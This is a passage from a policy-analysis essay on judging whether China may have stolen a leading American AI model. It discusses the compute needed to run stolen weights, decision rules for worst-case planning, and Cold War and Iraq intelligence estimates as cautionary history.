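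The table compares four sizes of facility, and the last column roughly estimates how many copies of a leading model would fit in each. American companies don't publish the size of their best models, so the estimates use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) according to scaling01. At one byte per parameter, one copy fills the memory of 35 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The estimates are upper limits because the model also needs some working memory.

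| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an outsider might notice | Copies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 28 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 285 |
| 100,000 | 150–200 MW | A very large power supply and constant maintenance | 2,850 |

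Relying on these signs means assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying, observers can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be hard to conceal. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

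The power figure for the largest site comes from Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. They thought a state would be more likely to hide such a cluster underground or disguise it as a factory than to put it on the seabed, mainly because a seabed cluster would be hard to maintain. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, it had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Many common faults need someone to replug or clean a part.

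China could run a stolen model in an ordinary data center that everyone knows about, so it wouldn't need a secret one. Satellite images can show the cooling towers and perhaps suggest how much power the site uses, but they can't show which model the chips are running. Hidden sites matter mainly because they make it harder to count China's total number of chips.

Much less compute could be available for a stolen model than Chinese companies have in general. 80,000 Hours says these companies get the best American chips mainly by renting them abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. A Chinese intelligence service would presumably hesitate to load stolen American weights onto machines that foreigners own and can inspect.

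### Does compute make theft unimportant?

A shortage of chips may limit what a rival gains from stealing a model, depending on what it wants to do with the model. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the cutting-edge chips and the data to develop a competitive frontier model. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference by being more efficient. Neither was talking about theft, but one can extend the argument to it. If compute decides the race, a stolen model should change little.

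Compute is almost no obstacle to running a few copies of a stolen model. Any state with an AI industry can easily supply thirty-five chips, or even a few hundred, and a shipping container could hold the hardware for two copies. A few copies could be enough to look for a flaw in widely used software, where one good discovery may be as useful as a hundred. For this kind of use, it also matters least whether the United States has a better model. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do instead of how far behind they are, since a system able to run a cyber campaign on its own is a threat whatever the Americans have. A government that follows this advice should take even a small probability of theft seriously if the model in question has such a capability.

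The objection is much stronger for work that needs huge numbers of copies, such as monitoring a population's messages or automating a large part of the economy. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold fewer than 300 copies. Each could handle many requests at once, but together they would still fall far short of serving a country. China could switch more of its known chips to the stolen model, but that would take them away from its own companies. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, which limits how much use a suspected thief could make of the copy. They also propose measuring how long the country would need to redirect its computing in an emergency, which indicates how much warning others might have.

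The evidence is mixed on how much theft would help a rival build a successor to the stolen model. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments rather than the final training of a model. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from what American companies have already done. A thief would get the result of the owner's experiments without repeating them, but would have to run its own to go further. Large training runs are also harder to hide than scattered copies of a model. A fault in one machine can interrupt a whole training run, whereas separate copies can keep running without that machine, so a secret training site needs more staff and spare parts coming and going.

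On the other hand, the thief could train its own models on the stolen model's output. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 billion tokens of output, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Someone who held the weights could generate as many answers as their chips allowed. The stolen model might also do some of the thief's AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI's contribution to AI research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training (CNAS 2026). But a company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI researchers, so this effect could also widen the American lead even if both sides had the same model.

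If the figures from 80,000 Hours are right, distillation, which copies only a model's answers, has already cut China's lag roughly in half. This suggests that copying is useful even when compute is scarce. Compute limits how widely China could use a stolen model and how quickly it could improve on it, but has much less effect on how good China's best model might be. Analysts therefore need separate estimates of quality and scale. Suspected theft can move the estimate of quality from six months behind to almost level, while the estimate of scale, which is based on the chip count, barely changes.

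## Worst-case planning: when it is prudent and when it misleads

Worst-case planning means preparing for the most dangerous capability a rival could plausibly have instead of the most likely one. For example, a US government that saw an 11 percent chance of theft might prepare for China to be only half a month behind, even though a lag of about six months is far more likely. Planners have no agreed test for what counts as plausible, and people who talk about planning for the worst may mean quite different decision rules.

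### Three decision rules

- Maximin compares the options by their worst outcomes and picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Probability matters only in deciding which outcomes are possible at all.
- Planning on a percentile means choosing a level of risk in advance, such as 5 percent, and preparing for whatever capability lies at that point in the estimate.
- Weighing by probability means multiplying each possible loss by its chance of happening and picking the option with the lowest total.

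Suppose a rival with a stolen copy would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared country, and that preparing costs 3 units and prevents all of it. A country that prepares loses 3 whether or not there was a theft, while a country that doesn't prepare loses 100 if there was a theft and nothing if there wasn't.

A maximin planner prepares no matter how unlikely theft is, because losing 3 is better than losing 100. A planner who uses the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate prepares once the chance of theft passes 5 percent, because the rival has a copy in the 5th-percentile case from then on. A planner who weighs losses by their probability prepares when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of theft, *L* is the loss that preparing would avoid and *C* is the cost of preparing. The threshold here is 3/100, or 3 percent.

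This calculation is the main argument for preparing against unlikely threats. A government could be 96 percent sure that nobody had stolen its model and still be right to prepare. A planner who uses the 5th percentile would do nothing in that case, even if the possible loss were 10,000, because a percentile doesn't account for the size of the loss.

*L* is the loss that preparing avoids, which may be much less than the damage a theft could do. Better security at the laboratory can't recover a stolen copy, though it may stop the next theft. Fixing flaws in the country's own software helps even if the rival has the model. If a measure prevented only half the damage, its threshold would double to 6 percent.

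### Counting the rival's reaction

Now suppose the rival sees the preparations and responds in a way that causes the first country a further loss of 9 units. The total loss from preparing is then 12, and the threshold rises to 12 percent. At an 11 percent chance of theft, doing nothing has an expected loss of 11, which is less than 12, so the government should wait. It will prepare only if it ignores the rival's reaction and compares 11 with 3.

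| Chance of theft | Maximin | 5th percentile | Weighing, reaction ignored | Weighing, reaction counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | Prepare | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 4% | Prepare | Wait | Prepare | Wait |
| 11% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare | Wait |
| 20% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |

The reaction doesn't change the maximin planner's choice, because a certain loss of 12 is still better than a possible loss of 100. That planner would accept any reaction that adds less than 97 to the loss.

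In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff writes that for much of the Cold War, American analysts treated Soviet intentions and forces as given, and almost never recognized that American policy, including their own estimates, might influence what the Soviet Union built. He attributes this partly to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive. Analysts who believe a rival is arming to attack have little reason to ask whether it is responding to their own country's actions.

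The figure of 9 is invented, and a real government would have to guess the real one. In the 11 percent case, the decision changes when the expected reaction costs more than 8, so a small error in the guess can reverse the decision. The response could also start further rounds of precautions, which would add to the cost.

But a government can choose less provocative measures. Repairing its own software threatens nobody, so the 3 percent threshold still applies. Blocking exports or rushing a model into military use is more likely to bring a response. As an example of the damage a response can do, JPMorganChase says that China's control of critical minerals has made Washington reluctant to retaliate, which limits a strategy of denying China technology. It also mentions the "rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed for RAND in 2026. Under this strategy, the United States would try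 to reduce both the risk of an attack meant to disrupt its AI progress and the harm if an adversary gained a military advantage from AI. A government whose estimate is 11 percent could take such defensive steps at once and save the more threatening ones until it had stronger evidence.

### Estimates and plans

A worst-case estimate, such as "China is half a month behind", is either true or false. A worst-case plan that prepares for that gap can be a good one even if China turns out to be six months behind, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

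Garthoff said nobody in Washington directly asked whether policy should address the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. He thought policymakers should decide this, but intelligence officers sometimes decided it for them by shading their estimates toward the most plausible worst case. The officers believed an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying more protection than necessary.

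If analysts put this caution into the estimate, planners may count it again. The threshold in the example is only 3 percent because the possible loss is so large. If an analyst believes the chance of theft is 2 percent but reports 4 percent to be safe, the government will prepare when, by its own threshold, it shouldn't. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* notes that policymakers need assumptions about both the likelihood of events and their consequences. A worst-case estimate mixes the two, and readers can't easily separate them.

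Lord Butler led a British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. In *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler, 2004), he found it reasonable for assessments to consider worst cases when the Ministry of Defence asked for help in planning possible military action. He wanted every assessment to state its purpose and make clear what its writers did not know. *Scientific Estimating*, a CIA article, likewise tells scientists to keep an estimate's purpose in mind, and says they are as tempted as anyone else to estimate the worst case.

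### How caution inflates estimates

Warnings can lose their qualifications as they move up a government. Suppose an analyst writes that China is probably about six months behind, but that there is an 11 percent chance that a theft has cut the lag to half a month. An official writes in a summary that the lag "could be as short as half a month". A minister who has read only the summary then tells a colleague that China is two weeks behind, which the analyst thought unlikely.

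Butler found that the main judgments in papers by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, sometimes left out doubts that appeared elsewhere in the same paper. He also found that a busy reader might miss the difference between "the intelligence indicates" and "the intelligence shows". He saw a risk that worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", would become the prevailing wisdom. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a chapter of the later Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes his finding that the committee had not always said when its estimates were worst-case.

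Analysts also have personal reasons to lean toward the worst case. Butler called it a truism that people highlight underestimates and forget overestimates, because they think overestimates do less damage. If an analyst expects to suffer ten times as much for missing a theft as for raising a false alarm, the analyst does best by warning whenever the chance of theft exceeds one in 11, or about 9 percent. The warning may still be useful to a government that knows this threshold. But a minister who takes it to mean that a theft probably happened will be badly misled, and even a careful minister may act too early if the rival's likely reaction means that action is justified only above 12 percent.

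This bias is probably worse for stolen AI models than for most weapons. A defector or a leaked document could one day prove that an analyst was wrong to dismiss a theft, but a false suspicion is much harder to disprove because a rival can hardly show that it has no copy anywhere. People who raise false alarms may therefore face almost no consequences.

Judging analysts by the result of a single case makes the problem worse, since a sound judgment can still turn out wrong. If an analyst gives many cases a 10 percent chance of theft, about one in ten should involve a theft. Checking this requires many similar cases, but Friedman (2025) points out in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that important national security events are rare enough to make such checks difficult.

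Money can also influence threat estimates. Garthoff writes that the intelligence chiefs of the American armed services cared so much about estimates of Soviet forces because those estimates affected their services' own programs. In the 1980s, he says, the Defense Department selected and embellished intelligence in its illustrated series *Soviet Military Power* to win support for the American buildup. In the AI debate, commercial interests are mixed. JPMorganChase says leading AI firms have argued in Washington that restrictions on exports and investment cut the revenue they need to stay ahead, so at least some companies have a reason to play the danger down.

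Estimates can also become too pessimistic when each part is a little too cautious. Suppose a planner assumes that China has stolen the best American model, has a large hidden cluster to run it on, and can adapt the model to its own chips within weeks. None of these assumptions sounds far-fetched, but if each has a one-in-ten chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is one in 1,000. Preparing for that combination fails even the 3 percent test.

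CIA analysts found a similar problem in their forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces in 1982. Garthoff explains that each projected weapons program could be reasonable on its own, but carrying out all of them would have required a massive and very unlikely increase in Soviet spending. Even the low forecasts were too high. The analysts couldn't tell which programs to cut from the forecast. They had a method for correcting the total by 1986, but that year's estimate went out without the footnote their director had proposed to explain the problem.

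An estimate of China's AI capabilities would have to account for a limited supply of chips, just as an estimate of Soviet capabilities had to account for a limited budget. Chips that are running a stolen model cannot train its successor at the same time, so an estimate that assumes the largest possible effort in both counts some chips twice.

### The case for assuming the worst

Defenders of worst-case planning have good answers to some of these criticisms. For example, the three assumptions about the stolen model may not be independent. A state that plans a theft carefully might secure the chips and engineers first, so if it has the model, it probably has those too. The chance that all three assumptions hold could then be close to one in ten, rather than the one in 1,000 that results from multiplying the probabilities as if they were unrelated.

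The most reasonable estimate can also miss a real threat. *Scientific Estimating* cites the estimate about Soviet missiles in Cuba as one that was wrong even though it was the best the evidence allowed. In September 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed with his own analysts and correctly expected the Soviet Union to deploy the missiles. Garthoff thinks the United States generally overstated the Soviet threat, but he names an important exception. From 1963 to 1968, American estimates of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy were consistently too low.

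These cases show that governments need to prepare for events they don't expect, but not that analysts should have reported those events as likely. Before the missiles arrived in Cuba, analysts could have called a deployment improbable while still estimating its probability and explaining its consequences. Officials could then have decided how closely to watch for it.

A harder objection is that using the threshold requires numbers nobody has. Friedman says practitioners in national security rarely assess uncertainty explicitly, and an official asked whether the chance of theft is 3 percent or 12 percent may have no good way to answer. Maximin doesn't require an estimate, but a government using the threshold often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below it. If its experts' estimates range from 1 to 8 percent and the threshold is 12 percent, their disagreement doesn't affect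 the decision. If the estimates range from 5 to 20 percent, the threshold can't settle the decision, and the case for reversible measures is stronger.

Some losses may also be so large that even a tiny probability justifies action. If the possible loss in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, the probability needed to justify action would fall from 3 percent to 0.03 percent. JPMorganChase says the Biden administration assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as humans at all mental work) was possible, and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first. This led the administration to put more weight on denying China technology.

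But the same reasoning applies to the danger of preparing. If the preparations added one percentage point to the chance of a war whose loss was also 10,000, the expected loss from preparing would rise by 100, and the threshold would return to about 1 percent. When both losses are enormous, the decision depends mostly on whether preparing removes more risk of one disaster than it adds of the other, so a worst-case plan that considers only the stolen model is incomplete. Jervis's argument that states with a margin of safety can wait for better evidence also fits this calculation, since a state that can survive a bad surprise has a smaller *L* and a higher threshold.

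### Assuming that China hides its best models

Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, has come close to making the worst case a permanent assumption. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said of China in May 2025, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added, "We should assume that at all times."

One could use the threshold argument to defend this as a planning rule, provided that the measures it supports are cheap enough. The commission had recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and Kuiken estimated that it would need $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. That is small compared with the $490 billion that J.P. Morgan estimates American firms spent on AI in 2025 alone. So the case against the program depends more on how China would respond than on the price.

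Kuiken dismissed the fear of setting off an arms race because, he said, one was basically under way already. In the example, this means the 9 units of reaction would come anyway, so the threshold should be 3 percent. But a race that has begun can still speed up. If American preparations caused only a third of the 9 units, the threshold would be 6 percent. Kuiken's argument holds fully only if nothing the United States does would make China try harder.

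"At all times" is harder to defend as an estimate, because no evidence could change it. Any Chinese release, weak or strong, would be taken as a sign that China was holding back something better. The claim also fits poorly with 80,000 Hours' finding that most Chinese companies publish their best models, though that is little evidence of what the Chinese state may have.

American companies also hold back models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If Chinese and American developers both have unreleased models a few months ahead of their public ones, the gap between the best private models may be about the same as the gap between the public ones. Comparing China's assumed private models with America's public ones would make China look stronger than it is. Analysts who assume that one side has hidden models should also estimate what the other side has hidden.

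In June 2026, Alex Stamos said it was "quite possible" that China had very good private models, which could mean anything from 5 to 50 percent. A government would need a probability from him before it could use his warning to choose between preparing and waiting. Axios also quotes him calling it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans have the best models just because they are American. That is a fair objection to judging a rival by its nationality, but it doesn't count against an American lead inferred from test scores and chip counts.

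### What the DeepSeek surprise showed

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the best-known case of American observers underrating Chinese AI. JPMorganChase says the release showed that the gap between American and Chinese AI was far narrower than many had expected. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior American officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead. The Washington Times reported in July 2025 that DeepSeek's progress challenged that assessment, and that DeepSeek was the first developer outside the United States to replicate OpenAI's advance in reasoning models.

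OpenAI's estimate may have been more accurate than the reaction to R1 suggests. Epoch AI's index, which covers the period of R1's release, never shows Chinese models less than four months behind. By that measure, R1 was consistent with the low end of OpenAI's range. Many people were surprised because they had expected a much larger gap, or had not expected a Chinese company to do so well with so little compute.

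R1 also gives only limited support to Kuiken's assumption. DeepSeek published the model, so people were surprised by work they had not followed or had underrated, not by a model that China was keeping secret. A planner who had allowed for a lag of 3.5 months, the cautious figure in the earlier example without theft, would have been ready for it, though choosing that figure in 2024 would have taken good judgment or luck because the example uses some data from after R1. The episode supports giving ranges and taking the low end seriously much more than it supports assuming near-parity. One underestimate is weak evidence of bias unless someone also counts the times when Chinese models did worse than expected.

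### Dismissing a rival as a copier

Suspicion of theft can also make a government underrate its rival. If officials believe that China's best models are copies, they may conclude that Chinese companies can't develop anything new. This effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. JPMorganChase describes the belief that China can imitate but not innovate as a fallacy that gave some American policymakers and companies a false sense of security, but it doesn't name any of them or show that accusations of copying caused the belief.

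A distilled model that can find flaws in software is just as dangerous to the software's owner as one that a company developed alone, so it would be a mistake to judge a capability's strength by its origin. The House Homeland Security Committee's description of much of China's progress as "apparent" could encourage that mistake by suggesting that the progress was not real. Copying matters more for forecasts. If distillation accounts for half of the progress that closed the gap, China may fall behind when it loses access to American models, though it will keep the models it has already trained.

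Even that forecast could be too optimistic. Companies can learn from what they copy, and shortages can push them to find their own methods. According to The Washington Times, Kuiken himself has noted that American export controls may be driving Chinese engineers toward alternative and novel solutions. Officials who expect China to stall once the copying stops could therefore be surprised again.

Low expectations of a rival can also increase the suspicion of theft. Suppose two analysts both put the chance that China has stolen a certain model at 5 percent, and then a Chinese company releases something unexpectedly good. Both think such a release would be 80 percent likely after a theft. The first analyst respects Chinese engineers and thinks it would be 40 percent likely without one. The second thinks they can only imitate, and puts it at 10 percent. After the release, the first analyst should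 put the chance of theft at about 10 percent and the second at about 30. If both would advise the government to prepare once the chance of theft reached 12 percent, the first would now advise it to wait and the second would advise it to prepare, although they differ only in their opinion of Chinese engineers.

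## Past estimates of hidden weapons programs

Famous misjudgments of hidden weapons programs include both overestimates and underestimates. If states tend to overestimate what a rival hides, overestimates should be much more common. During the Cold War, American analysts expected hundreds of Soviet bombers and missiles that never appeared, but they also missed most of a huge Soviet biological weapons program. They underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and badly overestimated it in 2002.

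### The bomber gap

The Soviet Union showed off its new heavy bomber, the Bison, at an air display in Moscow in 1955. It probably had only ten at the time. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts allowed for others under repair and concluded that there might be 40.

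The larger error came from projecting production forward. In 1956 the American agencies expected about 800 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1960. They also projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears (a propeller-driven bomber) for mid-1957, but the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) found only 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide, records that the forecast for 1960 then fell from 400–600 in the 1957 estimate to 100–200 a year later. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

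*Metz, France*, a page on the history of the U-2 flights, recounts that the American spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases in July 1956 and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The Air Force had claimed that there were almost 100. Forecasts of the Bison force still stayed high for more than a year, because the photographs didn't show how many bombers Soviet factories would deliver in three years. In 1956, Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, though the photographs later helped him refuse requests for still more bombers.

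### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In a 1968 review included in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970), CIA official Howard Stoertz called this the greatest overestimate of the period.

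The United States could track test flights of the Soviet ICBM, so it knew a good deal about how the missile performed, but it had very little evidence of how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, drafted a note in early 1961 saying that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers but felt they had no choice because the ICBM was such a grave threat. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production, and according to a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, analysts accepted in June 1959 that it had begun.

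Without direct evidence, analysts reasoned partly from what the Soviet Union might want. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian), from February 1960, calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would make the Soviet Union very likely to inflict severe damage on American bomber bases. The analysts saw no sign of the crash program this would require, so they assumed a smaller, steady buildup to 140–200. The method was weak because the value of a weapon to a rival, or of a stolen AI model, does not show that the rival has it.

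By August 1960 the agencies had conceded that such calculations depended too much on their assumptions. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* instead described three possible Soviet programs, and different agencies backed different ones.

The table gives the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in four successive estimates. It repeats the main estimate where the Army and Navy recorded no separate view. The August 1960 figures for 1961 come from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June 1961 figures from CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

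| Date of estimate | Main or CIA estimate for 1961 | Air Force, 1961 | Army and Navy, 1961 | Main or CIA estimate for mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 | Army and Navy, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 | 350–450 | 640 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 120 or more | A few | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 50 | 10–25 | 75–125 | 250 | 75–125 |

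Even 10–25 was somewhat too high, according to Stoertz. The number usually given for 1961 is four. By October 1963, the agencies had identified 18 missile complexes and estimated that 105–120 launchers were operational, according to the Office of the Historian. The September 1961 forecast was therefore about right, while the Air Force's August 1960 forecast was about six times too high.

In February 1960, every US intelligence agency estimated that the Soviet Union would have between 140 and 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, and all thought a larger force unlikely. The agencies agreed because they shared the same assumptions, and their estimates were all wrong. When they reviewed the evidence that summer, they widened the range to 50–200, which better reflected how little they knew. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their estimates were more accurate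 for ICBMs but less accurate for shorter-range missiles.

### What it meant to find no missile sites

Much of the dispute was about how to interpret a lack of evidence. As late as June 1961, the Americans could not confirm any ICBM launch sites outside the test range. Stoertz says the estimators concluded that the lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart believed there were at least 120 launchers, and his reasons included extreme Soviet secrecy and poor American coverage.

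The Army's estimate was closest to the truth, but its argument was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Not finding missiles was weak evidence, because the United States could not yet watch most of the places where they might be. The Air Force made a worse mistake by treating poor coverage as a reason to choose a number near the top of the range, when it only justified making the range wide.

Bird and Bird note that the greatest exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from them. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, insisted in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had acted in good faith. Both may be right, since the Air Force could have sincerely believed estimates that suited it. Self-interest also does not fully explain the exaggerations, because the Army and Navy overestimated the Soviet force in 1960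 too, although they had no ICBMs of their own for Congress to fund.

Satellite photographs settled the question after three years of argument. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The agencies still needed another year to reach a conclusion, partly because early satellite pictures showed little detail. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing, but the main estimate in June remained 50–100. In early September, the CIA's acting director told the president that this was "probably too high" (Cabell, 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*).

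Two weeks later, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) lowered the figure. By then the agencies knew that launch sites in the field looked much like those at the test range, and believed they had good coverage of more than half the area where sites were likely to be. Despite this evidence, the Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers.

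### The American buildup

The United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs after the Soviet successes of 1957. Soon after taking office, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara found that the missile gap was in America's favor, and he told reporters so. The Kennedy administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara defended planning for a "worst plausible case". He also admitted that the United States had ended up with more weapons than it needed, because in 1961 it could not be sure that the Soviet Union would keep its force small. In the September 1961 estimate, analysts no longer saw a missile gap, but they thought the Soviet Union might be able to add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Bargaining among the White House, Congress and the Air Force also affected the size of the American force, so false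 estimates explain only part of the buildup.

After overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, US intelligence began to underestimate them. In the mid-1960s, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected 600–700 operational Soviet launchers in fiscal year 1968, compared with 514–582 in the official estimate. The official estimate was one of a series of low forecasts that Garthoff described. Analysts may have been reluctant to predict another surge after their earlier error. This is plausible but hard to prove, since Soviet plans also changed during those years.

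### Team B

Critics used the low forecasts of the 1960s to argue that the CIA habitually underestimated the Soviet Union. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts, known as Team B, write competing estimates from the same secret evidence the agency's analysts used. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet strategic aims.

American satellites could count missile silos by then, so Team B focused mainly on the quality of Soviet weapons and what Soviet leaders wanted to do with them. Its members concluded that Moscow was seeking military superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. They also expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviet Union actually had.

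Team B's treatment of submarines is especially relevant to suspected theft. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to track American submarines without listening for them, but its members thought the Soviets had put so much effort into the problem that they might already have a secret system in operation. If analysts take finding a system as proof of a threat and finding none as a sign of one, they can learn nothing from the search. Michael Kuiken's advice to always assume that China's best models are hidden has the same weakness.

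Garthoff later judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had been wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the threat look bigger. The exercise helped opponents of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Saying it caused the American buildup of the 1980s would overstate its role, since the buildup also followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a change of president. The exercise shows that bringing in outsiders doesn't ensure a better estimate. Bush's critics had chosen outsiders who already took a darker view of Soviet aims, and nobody commissioned a third team with a more relaxed view.

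### Iraq before 1991

American agencies knew in the 1980s that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but generally thought it was years away from having any. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found several secret efforts to enrich uranium. One used electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and later abandoned. Western analysts had not expected Iraq to revive the old technique.

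Iraq had also started a crash program after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 to build a bomb from the enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the work. Secrecy had led to an underestimate of Iraq's nuclear program, and coalition aircraft left much of it intact because the people choosing targets did not know where it was.

AFIO (2014), an association of former American intelligence officers, notes that the war exposed advanced Iraqi weapons programs. Analysts had good reason to conclude that Iraq could hide a major program. Butler later thought that British analysts may have overreacted to earlier underestimates when assessing Iraq, and saw this as one source of their worst-case judgments.

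### Iraq in 2002–2003

Iraq destroyed most of its banned chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but did much of this in secret and kept poor records. It did not admit to an offensive biological weapons program until 1995. When it declared in 2002 that it had no such weapons, the claim was essentially true, but Iraq had lied before and could not account for everything it had made.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, American agencies thought in early 2002 that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's capacity. They had no direct evidence that any chemical or biological weapons remained, though they considered it possible. By October they judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, probably had up to 500 metric tons of them, and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

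Some agencies recorded dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the nuclear claim, and Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq intended its new drones mainly for biological attacks. The Air Force had given the highest missile estimates in 1961, but this time it was skeptical, on a subject it knew well.

AFIO describes the October estimate as an important part of the basis for Congress's vote to authorize force. But the administration had begun making its case for war before the agencies wrote the estimate, so a better estimate might not have prevented the invasion.

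After American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no sign that Iraq had tried to restart nuclear weapons production after 1991, no biological weapons stocks and no large chemical weapons stocks. The presidential commission that reviewed the intelligence failure, led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, wrote that the prewar assessments "were all wrong". According to the Arms Control Association, the commission thought American knowledge of weapons programs in Iran and North Korea was not much better.

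Silberman told reporters that the agencies had relied on assumptions from 1991 and had little new information, according to RFE/RL. This explains why they were willing to believe that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it explains less well why they became much surer during 2002. Carnegie considers the public American assessments fairly reasonable until October 2002, although the inspectors had left Iraq four years earlier. The commission found no political pressure on the analysts to change their conclusions, as Time's *no holds barred* reports, but it did not examine whether senior officials had exaggerated those conclusions in public.

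New evidence had settled the dispute over the missile gap, but it did not settle the one over Iraq. Inspectors returned in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles, but officials who were sure that the weapons existed concluded that Iraq had hidden them successfully. This was easier to argue than it had been for the Air Force in 1961, because a few tons of chemicals take up far less space than a missile complex.

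Saddam Hussein's own behavior made Iraq's weapons programs harder to assess. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it published its main report in 2004, concluded that Saddam wanted an end to sanctions but also wanted Iran to fear that he might still have banned weapons. He could not fully reassure Washington without also reassuring Iran.

China might have a similar problem if Washington falsely accused it of stealing a model. American officials might cite the distillation campaigns as a reason to distrust its denial, and China might also like being thought stronger than it was. Iraq is therefore a better guide than the missile gap to how a false suspicion of theft could persist, although the United States could search Iraq after defeating it, and nobody could search China that way.

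### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons site, but some respected scientists outside government found the Soviet explanation plausible. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections that could have settled the matter.

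American analysts suspected that the Soviet Union had an illegal biological weapons program, but they missed most of what it was doing. Western governments learned the program's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. It had employed tens of thousands of people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

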